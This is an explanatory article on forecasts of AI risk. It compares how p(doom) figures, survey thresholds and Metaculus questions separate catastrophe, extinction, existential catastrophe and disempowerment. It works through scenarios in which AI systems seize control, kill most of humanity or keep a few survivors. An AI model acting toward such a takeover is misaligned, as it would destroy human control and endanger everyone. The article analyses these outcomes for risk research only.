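# Extinction versus catastrophe in estimates of AI risk

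## What do catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe each mean?

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to lead to some very bad outcome, usually by a stated date. Depending on the forecast, that outcome may be the death of a tenth of humanity, the death of every human being, or a world in which everyone survives but AI systems hold all the power. The same person can give very different probabilities for these, so readers can learn little from a percentage unless they know which outcome it refers to.

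In public discussion, p(doom) is the usual shorthand for someone's probability of a terrible outcome from AI, but "doom" has no agreed meaning. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), some people who give a p(doom) mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

### The p(doom) figures of September 2026

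On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Others had given similar warnings before, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), backed Coxon the same night and gave a numerical estimate of the danger. News coverage then compared his estimate with earlier ones from more famous people: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many readers took all four estimates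 to be the odds of human extinction.

Hubinger's figure was for extinction. In the post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted, Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) was therefore accurate. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is a wider category, and gave no number. Coxon, in the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), called the word doom "kind of silly" and spoke of human extinction instead.

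Amodei's 25% estimate is for a vaguer outcome. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Going "really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction. Axios nevertheless told its readers the question was about AI destroying humanity, and Windows Central wrote of a 25 percent chance of AI "dooming us all". Musk's estimate was even vaguer. He said in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", according to *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He called AI a significant existential threat at the same event, but "goes bad" could involve any number of deaths.

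Hinton has applied his estimate of 10% to 20% to more than one outcome. In a 2025 television interview, he gave it as the risk that AI will eventually take control from humans, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Fortune quoted him as saying there was a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". In a podcast that June, he gave the same figure as the chance that "they'll wipe us out", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). By September 2026, Axios was reporting it as his estimate of the risk of human extinction. These statements agree if Hinton thinks that a takeover would almost always kill everyone. He may instead have been speaking loosely, as his own comments suggest. He told the podcast that the figure was "just gut", and in August 2026 he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is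 "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

Estimates also differ in the period they cover. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an online essay against the term, says that people may use it to mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The essay adds that these chances could be very different, and that people who disagree about one may have quite different reasons from people who disagree about another.

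Two other reactions from that week show why one probability is not enough to describe AI risk. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently. "If that happens then most people could die," he added. He thus treated deaths as a possible result of losing control, and did not claim that everyone would die. The computer scientist Cal Newport attacked the Anthropic posts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and create existential risk, but he expects unsupervised agents with hacking tools to do a great deal of harm. Someone with that view would give extinction a low probability and lesser disasters a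 higher one.

### Definitions

A catastrophe, in the usage that forecasting tournaments have made common, is an event that kills at least 10% of living humans within five years, which is more than 800 million people out of a little over 8 billion. Extinction means that no humans remain alive, although the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

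Existential catastrophe differs from the other two terms because it depends on what humanity could still become. The concept goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called risks that are both global and terminal "existential". "Terminal" covers both death and harm that permanently cripples its victims, and one of Bostrom's examples at the local scale is permanent enslavement. An existential risk is therefore one whose outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

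Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as one caused by a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into anything more advanced. In a "shriek", an advanced successor to humanity does arise but realizes only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things people now value. Only the definition of a bang includes extinction. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them, though he called both extremely horrible.

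The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the cases by the kind of future in which humanity gets stuck: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact but locked into a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* warns against confusing the term with "the end of the world" in the loose sense, since a collapse must at least be global to count.

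Extinction is nearly always an existential catastrophe, but Greaves (2023) describes exceptions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can qualify. Greaves also argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if successors take over with the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. These successors might be a later product of evolution or something that humans built. Greaves even allows for an AI that feels nothing itself but creates large numbers of beings with good lives. Ord's definition also allows for successors. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes his remark that "humanity" is not supposed to exclude successors to our species. A forecaster who counts only humans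 would still record all of these futures as extinction.

Existential catastrophe without extinction would be much more common than extinction without existential catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. In another example, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves survivors at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns.

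This breadth makes the definition harder to apply, however. Greaves notes that someone living through the start of such a regime could not know whether it was permanent. If "existential catastrophe" refers to value that humanity actually loses, that person could not be certain that one had happened. Greaves prefers to define the term by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. That helps a philosopher classify the event at the time, but it is less useful for a forecasting tournament, which needs an outcome that a referee can check.

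Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive control against human wishes. A takeover may lead to disempowerment, but disempowerment could also happen without one, if people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

People disagree about whether every case of disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* argued that, whatever Bostrom intended, most people use "existential risk" to mean something more substantial than failing to reach a mostly speculative potential. If humanity lived well on Earth while AI systems owned the rest of the universe, that would probably be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because the loss of potential would be permanent and drastic, but it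 would not be one in the narrower sense. The same commenter thought such a future very unlikely.

### Five scenarios

The table applies these definitions to five invented futures. In the last one, everybody outside the AI systems' care has died within five years.

| Scenario | Catastrophe? | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of humanity | Yes | No | No, provided civilization recovers | No |
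| A war leaves 300 million survivors | Yes | No | Only if civilization never recovers | No |
| Everyone is dead | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless worthy successors remain | Yes |
| Everyone is alive under permanent AI rule | No | No | Depends on how much that rule forecloses | Yes |
| AI systems keep a few thousand people | Yes | No, but yes in the XPT if fewer than 5,000 | Yes, with the same exception for successors | Yes |

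The war kills about 96% of humanity but does not cause extinction. Its entry in the fourth column depends on what the survivors do over the following centuries. Bostrom left that open when he discussed nuclear war, saying that some people might survive the first effects but civilization might still collapse. Permanent AI rule can be an existential catastrophe without mass deaths, so a survey that asks only about deaths would not count it, even if the respondents considered it as bad as extinction.

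The hardest case to classify is one in which an AI keeps a small number of humans alive. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers to pick the mildest scenario that they would still call doom. In one option, an AI keeps around a thousand humans in a space station forever. In another, it shelters around a thousand in a bunker while its expansion overheats the Earth, and humans eventually repopulate the planet. Humanity shrinks to about the same size in both scenarios but regains the Earth only in the second.

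None of the columns records whether an AI takeover happened, because the same death toll can have different causes. Everyone might die after AI systems seized control, or because a human group used AI to make a weapon.

### From catastrophe to extinction

An event that kills everyone within five years has also killed 10% of humanity, so it is a catastrophe as well as an extinction. This allows a forecaster to split the probability of extinction into two factors:

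P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

The probability of extinction is the chance that a catastrophe happens multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it happens. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 12% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 and a 25% chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. The forecaster's probability of extinction is then 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3%, and the other 9% is the probability of a catastrophe with survivors. Mistaking the 12% for the probability of extinction would overstate the forecaster's estimate fourfold. The 25% is the extinction ratio, which is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe from the same cause.

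Both probabilities must refer to the same cause and the same period. The formula also assumes that extinction always involves a catastrophe. But humanity might die out over several centuries because too few children were born, without any event that killed a tenth of the population in five years. A complete calculation would add a separate term for such cases, though it would probably be small over a few decades.

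The probability of a takeover can be split in the same way. If Hinton's 10% to 20% is his probability of a takeover, then his probability of extinction from a takeover is that figure multiplied by the share of takeovers he expects to kill everyone. The result is lower than 10% to 20% unless he expects every takeover to kill everyone.

Many forecasts that use these terms come from groups. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. A domain expert is a specialist in the hazard, such as an epidemiologist for pandemics or a machine learning researcher for AI. Organizers usually summarize a group's forecasts by the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. A few very high answers raise the mean, or ordinary average, but hardly move the median. For example, the Sizzltek wiki gives a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5% for a 2023 survey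 that asked AI researchers about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years.

The formula should hold for each person's own estimates, but not necessarily for the medians of a group's estimates. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 40%, and the chance of extinction given catastrophe at 50%, 10% and 20%. Their probabilities of extinction are then 1%, 1% and 8%, with a median of 1%. Multiplying the median chance of catastrophe (10%) by the median chance of extinction given catastrophe (20%) gives 2%, twice the actual median.

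## Where do forecasters set the numerical thresholds, and why?

Forecasting questions about AI disasters use thresholds ranging from 50 deaths to the death of everyone. For each threshold, the table gives the fewest deaths that would meet it and the most people who could still be alive, assuming a world population of 8.3 billion.

| Threshold | Fewest deaths | Most survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 50, or none if the damage is large enough | 8.3 billion |
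| 1 million deaths | 1 million (0.01%) | 8.3 billion |
| 10% within five years | 830 million | 7.5 billion |
| 1 billion deaths | 1 billion (12%) | 7.3 billion |
| 60% within five years | 5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 95% within 25 years (near-extinction) | 7.9 billion | 415 million |
| Population below 1 million for a million years | 8.3 billion (99.99%) | Just under 1 million |
| Population below 5,000 | All but 4,999 people | 4,999 |
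| Zero | Everyone | None |

The thresholds for near-extinction and extinction are far apart. A 95% loss would leave about 415 million people, more than the population of the United States and about 80,000 times the XPT's cut-off of 5,000 for extinction.

### Reasons for the numbers

The lowest threshold is the easiest to check. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Such an event could happen within a few years, and news reports could confirm it, so researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened. They cannot do that for extinction by 2100.

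If a threshold can be met by financial damage alone, an event may reach it without killing anyone. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, an essay that compares questions from two forecasting sites, describes one on the prediction market Manifold that requires 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would meet both this threshold and the Institute's, even though the Institute's death threshold is only 50. Another Manifold question counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths are equivalent to $1 billion. It counts only direct damage, excluding falls in share prices caused by lost reputation. A reader of the essay explained that this exclusion matters because the sudden popularity of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had an effect on technology companies on the order of $1 trillion.

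MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts how severe various AI risks could become. The top level of the severity scale, in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, covers more than 1 million deaths or an existential threat to humanity. An accident that killed 2 million people would get the same rating as one that killed everyone. An advantage of the 1 million threshold is that many past events have crossed it. *STAT 165 Final Project* (Bobick and Mackin, 2024), a student forecast of when Earth's population will fall below 400 million, used a list of pandemics that each killed at least a million people to estimate how often such events occur.

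A loss of 10% of the world's population has much less precedent. Bobick and Mackin estimate that the 1918 influenza, the worst modern pandemic, killed between 1% and 5.4%. Forecasters who consider a 10% loss therefore have to reason about an event worse than any modern pandemic.

A percentage is also a more consistent threshold than a fixed number of deaths over a long period, because the population changes. In a 2008 survey, experts gave estimates for 1 million deaths, 1 billion deaths and extinction. One billion people were about 15% of humanity then, are 12% now, and would be about 10% of the population the United Nations projects for 2100.

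The 10% threshold was already in use on the forecasting site Metaculus before the XPT. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) covers a fall during any period of five years. The XPT question was whether a given cause would kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Births can offset deaths only in the Metaculus version. Births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year, or 350 million over five years. If that surplus continued, a disaster would have to kill almost 1.2 billion people to reduce the population by 10%, compared with 830 million for the XPT's version.

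The near-extinction threshold comes from the same Metaculus series, called Ragnarök. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* explains that an event must reduce the population by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25 years. The longer period leaves time for famine or disease to kill people who survived the original disaster. A 95% threshold also leaves survivors who could, in principle, settle the question and collect on a correct bet, which would be impossible if everyone died.

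The XPT's cut-off of 5,000 is close to estimates of the smallest population that can survive in the wild. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* cites a review of such estimates for many species, with a median of 4,169 individuals. If a human population below 5,000 would almost certainly die out, forecasters can count it as extinct while some people are still alive. But the median is not specific to humans, and the essay notes that survivors with the technology to edit their DNA might avoid the effects of inbreeding. The cut-off is also very hard to reach. One XPT team estimated that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, so a disaster could kill everyone else on Earth without meeting the threshold.

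Zero survivors is the simplest threshold to define, but no human could confirm when it was reached. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), for example, asks when the last human will die.

Funders can also influence which questions forecasters answer. The XPT's funders worried that discussing pathogens might spread dangerous information. The organizers therefore kept one of the pathogen questions out of the main tournament and covered the subject in a separate survey afterwards.

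### What counts as AI being the cause?

Questions about causes need detailed wording, as the XPT's published text for nuclear weapons shows. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Both direct and proximate causes counted. For example, an incident would still qualify if the explosions killed fewer than 10% but the resulting nuclear winter raised the total above 10%.

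The text used a "but-for" test, borrowed from law, to decide whether nuclear weapons were a proximate cause. They qualified only if the event would have been impossible or extremely unlikely without their substantial involvement in the year before it. The text also gave a rule of thumb that if the weapons could have failed unexpectedly without making the event much less likely, they were not a proximate cause. A panel of experts would decide cases where reasonable people disagreed.

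The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) applies the same test. It uses the XPT's cut-off and requires AI to have been substantially involved within one year before the event. One war can therefore count as both a nuclear disaster and an AI disaster. Suppose an AI system misreads radar data and a government launches its missiles in response. If the war would not have happened without both the AI system and the missiles, both were proximate causes. Adding the probabilities of nuclear and AI catastrophe would then count that war twice.

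Other questions set different conditions for AI's role. The Ragnarök series requires that a catastrophe result "principally" from the deployment of AI systems, so if a disaster involved both an AI system and missiles, a judge would have to decide which mattered more. Some Metaculus questions about smaller disasters require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, which rules out attacks that people order AI to carry out. They also exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system properly. The Manifold question that converts deaths into dollars excludes disasters in which an AI system only helps people develop a weapon and plays no part in the decisions that lead to its use. The Manifold question with a threshold of 1 million deaths or $100 billion, however, includes misuse and AI-assisted war.

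A 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project, which brought together 11 skeptics about AI risk and 11 people concerned about it, used a much broader test. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) counts AI as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel would believe that the catastrophe would not have occurred without AI developments after 2022. The panel would consist of researchers employed by the project's funder, half working on global health and well-being and half on long-run risks. The test had no one-year limit and did not require AI to be substantially involved. By 2090, AI may have influenced so much of history that the test could cover almost any disaster, although the 80% requirement makes it somewhat stricter. After an extinction, the panel's judgment would have to be hypothetical because nobody would be left to serve on it.

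One survey went further still, counting any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Its author acknowledged that this seems to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system, built in time, would have prevented.

The choice of test matters more as AI spreads through the economy. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the routes that do not depend on AI were still substantial risks. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

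### Time limits, births and altered humans

Time limits exclude some very large disasters. If something killed 9% of humanity every five years, about 60% of the original population would be dead after half a century, but no five-year period would meet the definition of a catastrophe. Deadlines have a similar effect. The XPT's five-year period had to end before the date in the question, so a war that began in 2098 and whose death toll passed 10% of humanity in 2101 would not count as a catastrophe by 2100. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021) allows more time for near-extinction. One of its questions closes at the end of 2099 but resolves at the end of 2124, so the effects of a catastrophe in 2099 have 25 years to develop.

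If women everywhere had an average of one child, each generation would be about half as large as the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population would eventually shrink by about 11% every five years (1 − 0.5^(5/30) ≈ 0.11), although the decline would take decades to reach that speed. That would meet the criteria of Tamay's question even if nobody died early. It would not meet the XPT's criteria, because the cause named in the question would not have killed anyone. Low birth rates could not meet the near-extinction threshold either, because most people alive today would still be alive in 25 years even if births stopped completely.

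A forecaster must also decide who counts as human. Rosenberg and colleagues define a human as a biological creature who is descended from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births, can have viable offspring with them, or would be recognized as a member of the genus *Homo* by at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022. If all humans chose to become digital, that would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans would remain. This exemption applies only if everyone makes that choice. If all but 900,000 people uploaded their minds, the biological population could remain below 1 million indefinitely, and a panel of the funder's researchers would have to decide whether that was a catastrophe.

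Bobick and Mackin used a much narrower definition of the human population, excluding people who live permanently on other planets and people who cannot live without a mechanical or electronic brain implant. If enough people chose such implants, the number of humans counted on Earth could fall below 400 million while everyone remained healthy. This would count as an AI catastrophe in their model, because they classified the replacement of unaltered humans by cyborgs as one. They also had to assume that the population would be directly observable, since most sources of information would be out of date after a mass extinction.

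### Unrecoverable collapse

For the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. Its researchers interviewed experts but could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk, so the project used those two.

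As Rosenberg and colleagues define it, an unrecoverable collapse happens if either of these conditions begins before 2100 and lasts continuously for at least a million years:

- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- the human population stays below 1 million

World GDP in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the first condition requires a fall of about 99%. A billion people living on slightly less than $1,000 a year each would meet it. A million years is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Nobody could wait that long to check a forecast, but the threshold means that forecasters should exclude a collapse from which humanity recovers after a few centuries, or even after 100,000 years.

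The main objection to this definition is that many AI takeovers would not meet either condition. One critic estimated that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe from AI takeover. The critic expects an AI-run economy to grow enormously, keeping world GDP far above $1 trillion, and expects whoever is in power to keep some humans alive. For example, AI systems might kill billions of people during a takeover, then give the survivors a billionth of all resources. That could be enough to support a very large human population, but humans would have permanently lost nearly everything else. AI systems might also gain legal rights, compete peacefully and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth without killing anyone. The critic granted that people may disagree about how bad the peaceful case would be.

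This objection is convincing if the aim is to measure existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it. Thresholds for GDP and population can detect the collapse of civilization, but an AI takeover may leave a thriving civilization that humans no longer control. The thresholds are more useful for forecasters who expect AI to kill nearly everyone, as many of the concerned participants appear to have expected.

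Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about another threshold, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. This raised the skeptics' median estimate from 0.12% to 1% and the concerned group's from 20% to 32%. A further survey covered a 50% fall in population and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The rating was meant to capture a world in which most people survive but live badly.

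Another question was when AI would dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. This is closer to disempowerment, but the researchers accepted that it was highly imperfect. It would include a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, and it is unclear how it would apply if humans merged with AI. The critic suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That question would still need a second condition to exclude AI systems that people had deliberately chosen as successors and would still approve of in hindsight.

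### A war that kills 60%

Suppose that AI causes a war in 2040 that kills 60% of humanity within a year. The population then falls by about 16% a year, from 3.3 billion to 4,000 in 2120. Low birth rates alone can't cause such a fast decline, so people must still be dying of hunger, disease or violence.

The war counts as a catastrophe under every definition in the table up to the one that requires 60% of people to die within five years. It becomes a near-extinction in about 2052, when the population falls below 415 million. If the decline had been slower at first and 500 million people had still been alive in 2065, the war would not count as a near-extinction, even if only 4,000 people remained in 2120.

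The XPT counts humanity as extinct once the population falls below 5,000. If about 120,000 people were alive in 2100 and the population did not fall below 5,000 until about 2119, a forecaster who predicted extinction by 2100 would be wrong. Humanity would count as extinct from about 2119, although thousands of people would still be alive and their descendants might recover.

The answer for 2100 could be different under the project's definition of unrecoverable collapse. The population falls below 1 million in about 2088, so the million-year period begins before the deadline. If the last 4,000 people die out, the war will count as an existential catastrophe. If their numbers instead grow by 1% a year, they will pass 1 million after about 550 years, and the population condition will no longer be met. The GDP condition could still be met after that, because a million people would need to produce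 $1 million each to bring world GDP up to $1 trillion.

Whether AI caused the eventual extinction is also uncertain. The but-for test requires AI to have been involved within a year before "the event". AI passes if the event is the war, but not if it is the fall below 5,000 in 2119, because AI was then involved nearly 80 years too early. The XPT's nuclear text supports treating the war as the event, since it counted deaths from a nuclear winter as part of the original incident, but an expert panel would have to decide whether eight decades of decline were still part of the war. The panel described by Rosenberg and colleagues would not face this problem, because it would only have to decide whether the collapse would have happened without AI developments after 2022.

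## What did the first tiered forecasts find, from 2008 to the Metaculus series?

In July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks and ran an informal survey of the participants. They gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight hazards would kill at least 1 million people before 2100, at least 1 billion people, or everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

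| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
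| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Nanotech weapons are a hypothetical product of molecular manufacturing, in which trillions of tiny machines would build almost anything from simple raw materials. Some rows overlap; for example, a nuclear war counts under both nuclear wars and all wars.

The median estimate for superintelligent AI was 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction. Every other hazard had a lower median for extinction than for a billion deaths. The difference was largest for natural pandemics, where the median fell from 60% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction.

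Going from a million deaths to a billion is a thousandfold increase, but going from a billion to everyone was less than a sevenfold increase in 2008, when the world population was about 6.7 billion. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post from four days after the conference, Sandberg wrote that many disasters follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same number. If natural pandemics followed a power law all the way up, the medians of 60% and 5% would imply a chance of about 2.5% that one kills everyone. The participants' median was 50 times lower, so they apparently expected something, perhaps isolation or immunity, to protect the last survivors. The same calculation for AI gives about 4%, slightly less than their answer of 5%, so they do not seem to have expected any such protection in an AI disaster.

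Talks at the conference supported that view. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, speakers accepted that nuclear war and nuclear terrorism could not cause human extinction, but argued that self-improving AI and nanotechnology could. One speaker's estimates of immediate deaths in a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia add up to 133 million to 286 million. To reach a billion deaths, such a war would have to kill most of its victims later, and Sandberg's post identified famine after failed crops as the main cause of those deaths. In contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that there would be no final battle against an unfriendly AI and nowhere to hide from it. Anyone who accepted this would expect few AI disasters to stop at a billion deaths.

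Even so, some participants may have considered extinction less likely than a billion deaths, even though the medians were the same. Suppose three people give 2%, 5% and 20% for a billion deaths from AI, and 1%, 5% and 10% for extinction. Both medians are 5%, although two of the three people gave extinction a lower probability. Missing answers could also have hidden a difference. Sandberg and Bostrom omitted blanks from the medians and acknowledged that some of them might have meant zero. If participants who thought that AI could kill a billion people but not everyone left the extinction box empty, the published median for extinction could be too high.

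### Who answered in 2008

The participants came from many disciplines, and most specialized in hazards other than AI. Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists topics from supernovae to the insurance industry but does not mention AI, despite Yudkowsky's talk. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers as dots but did not state how many people responded.

People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do, which may have raised the estimates. They may also know more about the subject, and the survey had no comparison group to separate the two effects.

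Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt and named two biases. Unpacking bias is the tendency to give a higher total probability to possibilities listed separately than to the same possibilities under one heading. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, which is a particular problem after several days of talks about disasters. In the blog post, Sandberg criticized the whole method more strongly, writing that asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

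Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) added in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that people who fill in a survey at a conference may influence each other. This would make their median less reliable, because errors tend to cancel out when they are independent. Of the 66 sources on existential hazards that they reviewed, all those that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, as the Oxford survey did.

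The survey also measured only deaths, so it had no column for a totalitarian world government, which several participants suggested when invited to name other serious risks.

### Three questions on Metaculus

The Ragnarök series, which Tamay Besiroglu began on Metaculus in October 2018, broke the problem into conditional questions. For AI, there are three:

- **Catastrophe question:** will the human population fall by at least 10% within five years by 2100?
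- **Cause question:** if such a catastrophe occurs, will it be due to an AI failure?
- **95% question:** if an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by at least 95%?

Besiroglu, who writes on the site as Tamay, opened the catastrophe question on October 11. The cause question followed two days later, and the 95% question in January 2019. Multiplying the three answers gives the probability of near-extinction from AI:

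P(near-extinction from AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause given catastrophe) × P(95% loss given AI catastrophe)

In October 2024, Metaculus displayed a 30% chance of a catastrophe, a 37% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred, and a 68% chance that a catastrophe caused by AI would result in near-extinction. Multiplying the first two gives about an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives about a 7.5% chance of near-extinction from AI.

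Different groups produced the three numbers. By autumn 2024, 347 people had answered the catastrophe question but only 226 the 95% question. The 7.5% is therefore not the median of any one group's estimates of near-extinction. The formula also works best if there is at most one catastrophe before 2100. If a nuclear war killed 10% of humanity in 2030 and an AI disaster did the same in 2060, forecasters would have to decide which one the cause question was about.

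Forecasters disagree widely even before the 95% question. In August 2025, the catastrophe question had 398 forecasters and a median of 35%, with a displayed range of 10% to 60%, according to Tamay's question page. An undated Metaculus reading of the cause question, with 384 forecasters, had a median of 30% and a range of 10% to 66.6%. Someone at the bottom of both ranges would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and someone at the top of both at 40%.

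### The results for 2022 and 2023

Besiroglu did the multiplication for each hazard in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and later updated the results. These are the figures for June 2022 and September 2023, all for events by 2100:

| Hazard | Catastrophe, 2022 | Catastrophe, 2023 | Near-extinction, 2022 | Near-extinction, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
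| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% | No figure | No figure |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 1.52% | 0.11% | 0.13% |

The estimates for an AI catastrophe and for near-extinction from AI both roughly doubled in 15 months. The near-extinction estimate rose almost entirely because the estimate for a catastrophe did. The implied chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity rose only from 51% to 55%. The estimate for near-extinction from nuclear war stayed at 0.06%, even though the estimate for a nuclear catastrophe rose by half. By the 2023 estimates, an AI catastrophe was about twice as likely as a nuclear one, but near-extinction from AI was more than 50 times as likely as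 near-extinction from nuclear war.

If the hazards are independent, the 2023 figures combine to about 12% for any catastrophe and 3.7% for any near-extinction. Besiroglu's text still has older totals of about 17% and 1.9%, which cannot be right for the updated table, where the near-extinction figure for AI alone is 3.39%. Independence is doubtful, as Besiroglu acknowledged, because one catastrophe could make another worse.

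In an undated earlier version of the post, AI's estimate for catastrophe was 3.99%, still slightly below the 4.18% each for nuclear war and biotechnology. AI's estimate for near-extinction was 1.88%, already far above the 0.29% for nuclear war and 0.17% for biotechnology.

The largest change from the Oxford survey was in nanotechnology. In 2008, the median estimate for extinction was 5% for both nanotech weapons and superintelligent AI. By 2023, the Metaculus figures for near-extinction were 0.01% for nanotechnology and 3.39% for AI. The AI figure was also below its 2008 median, even though near-extinction is an easier threshold to reach than extinction.

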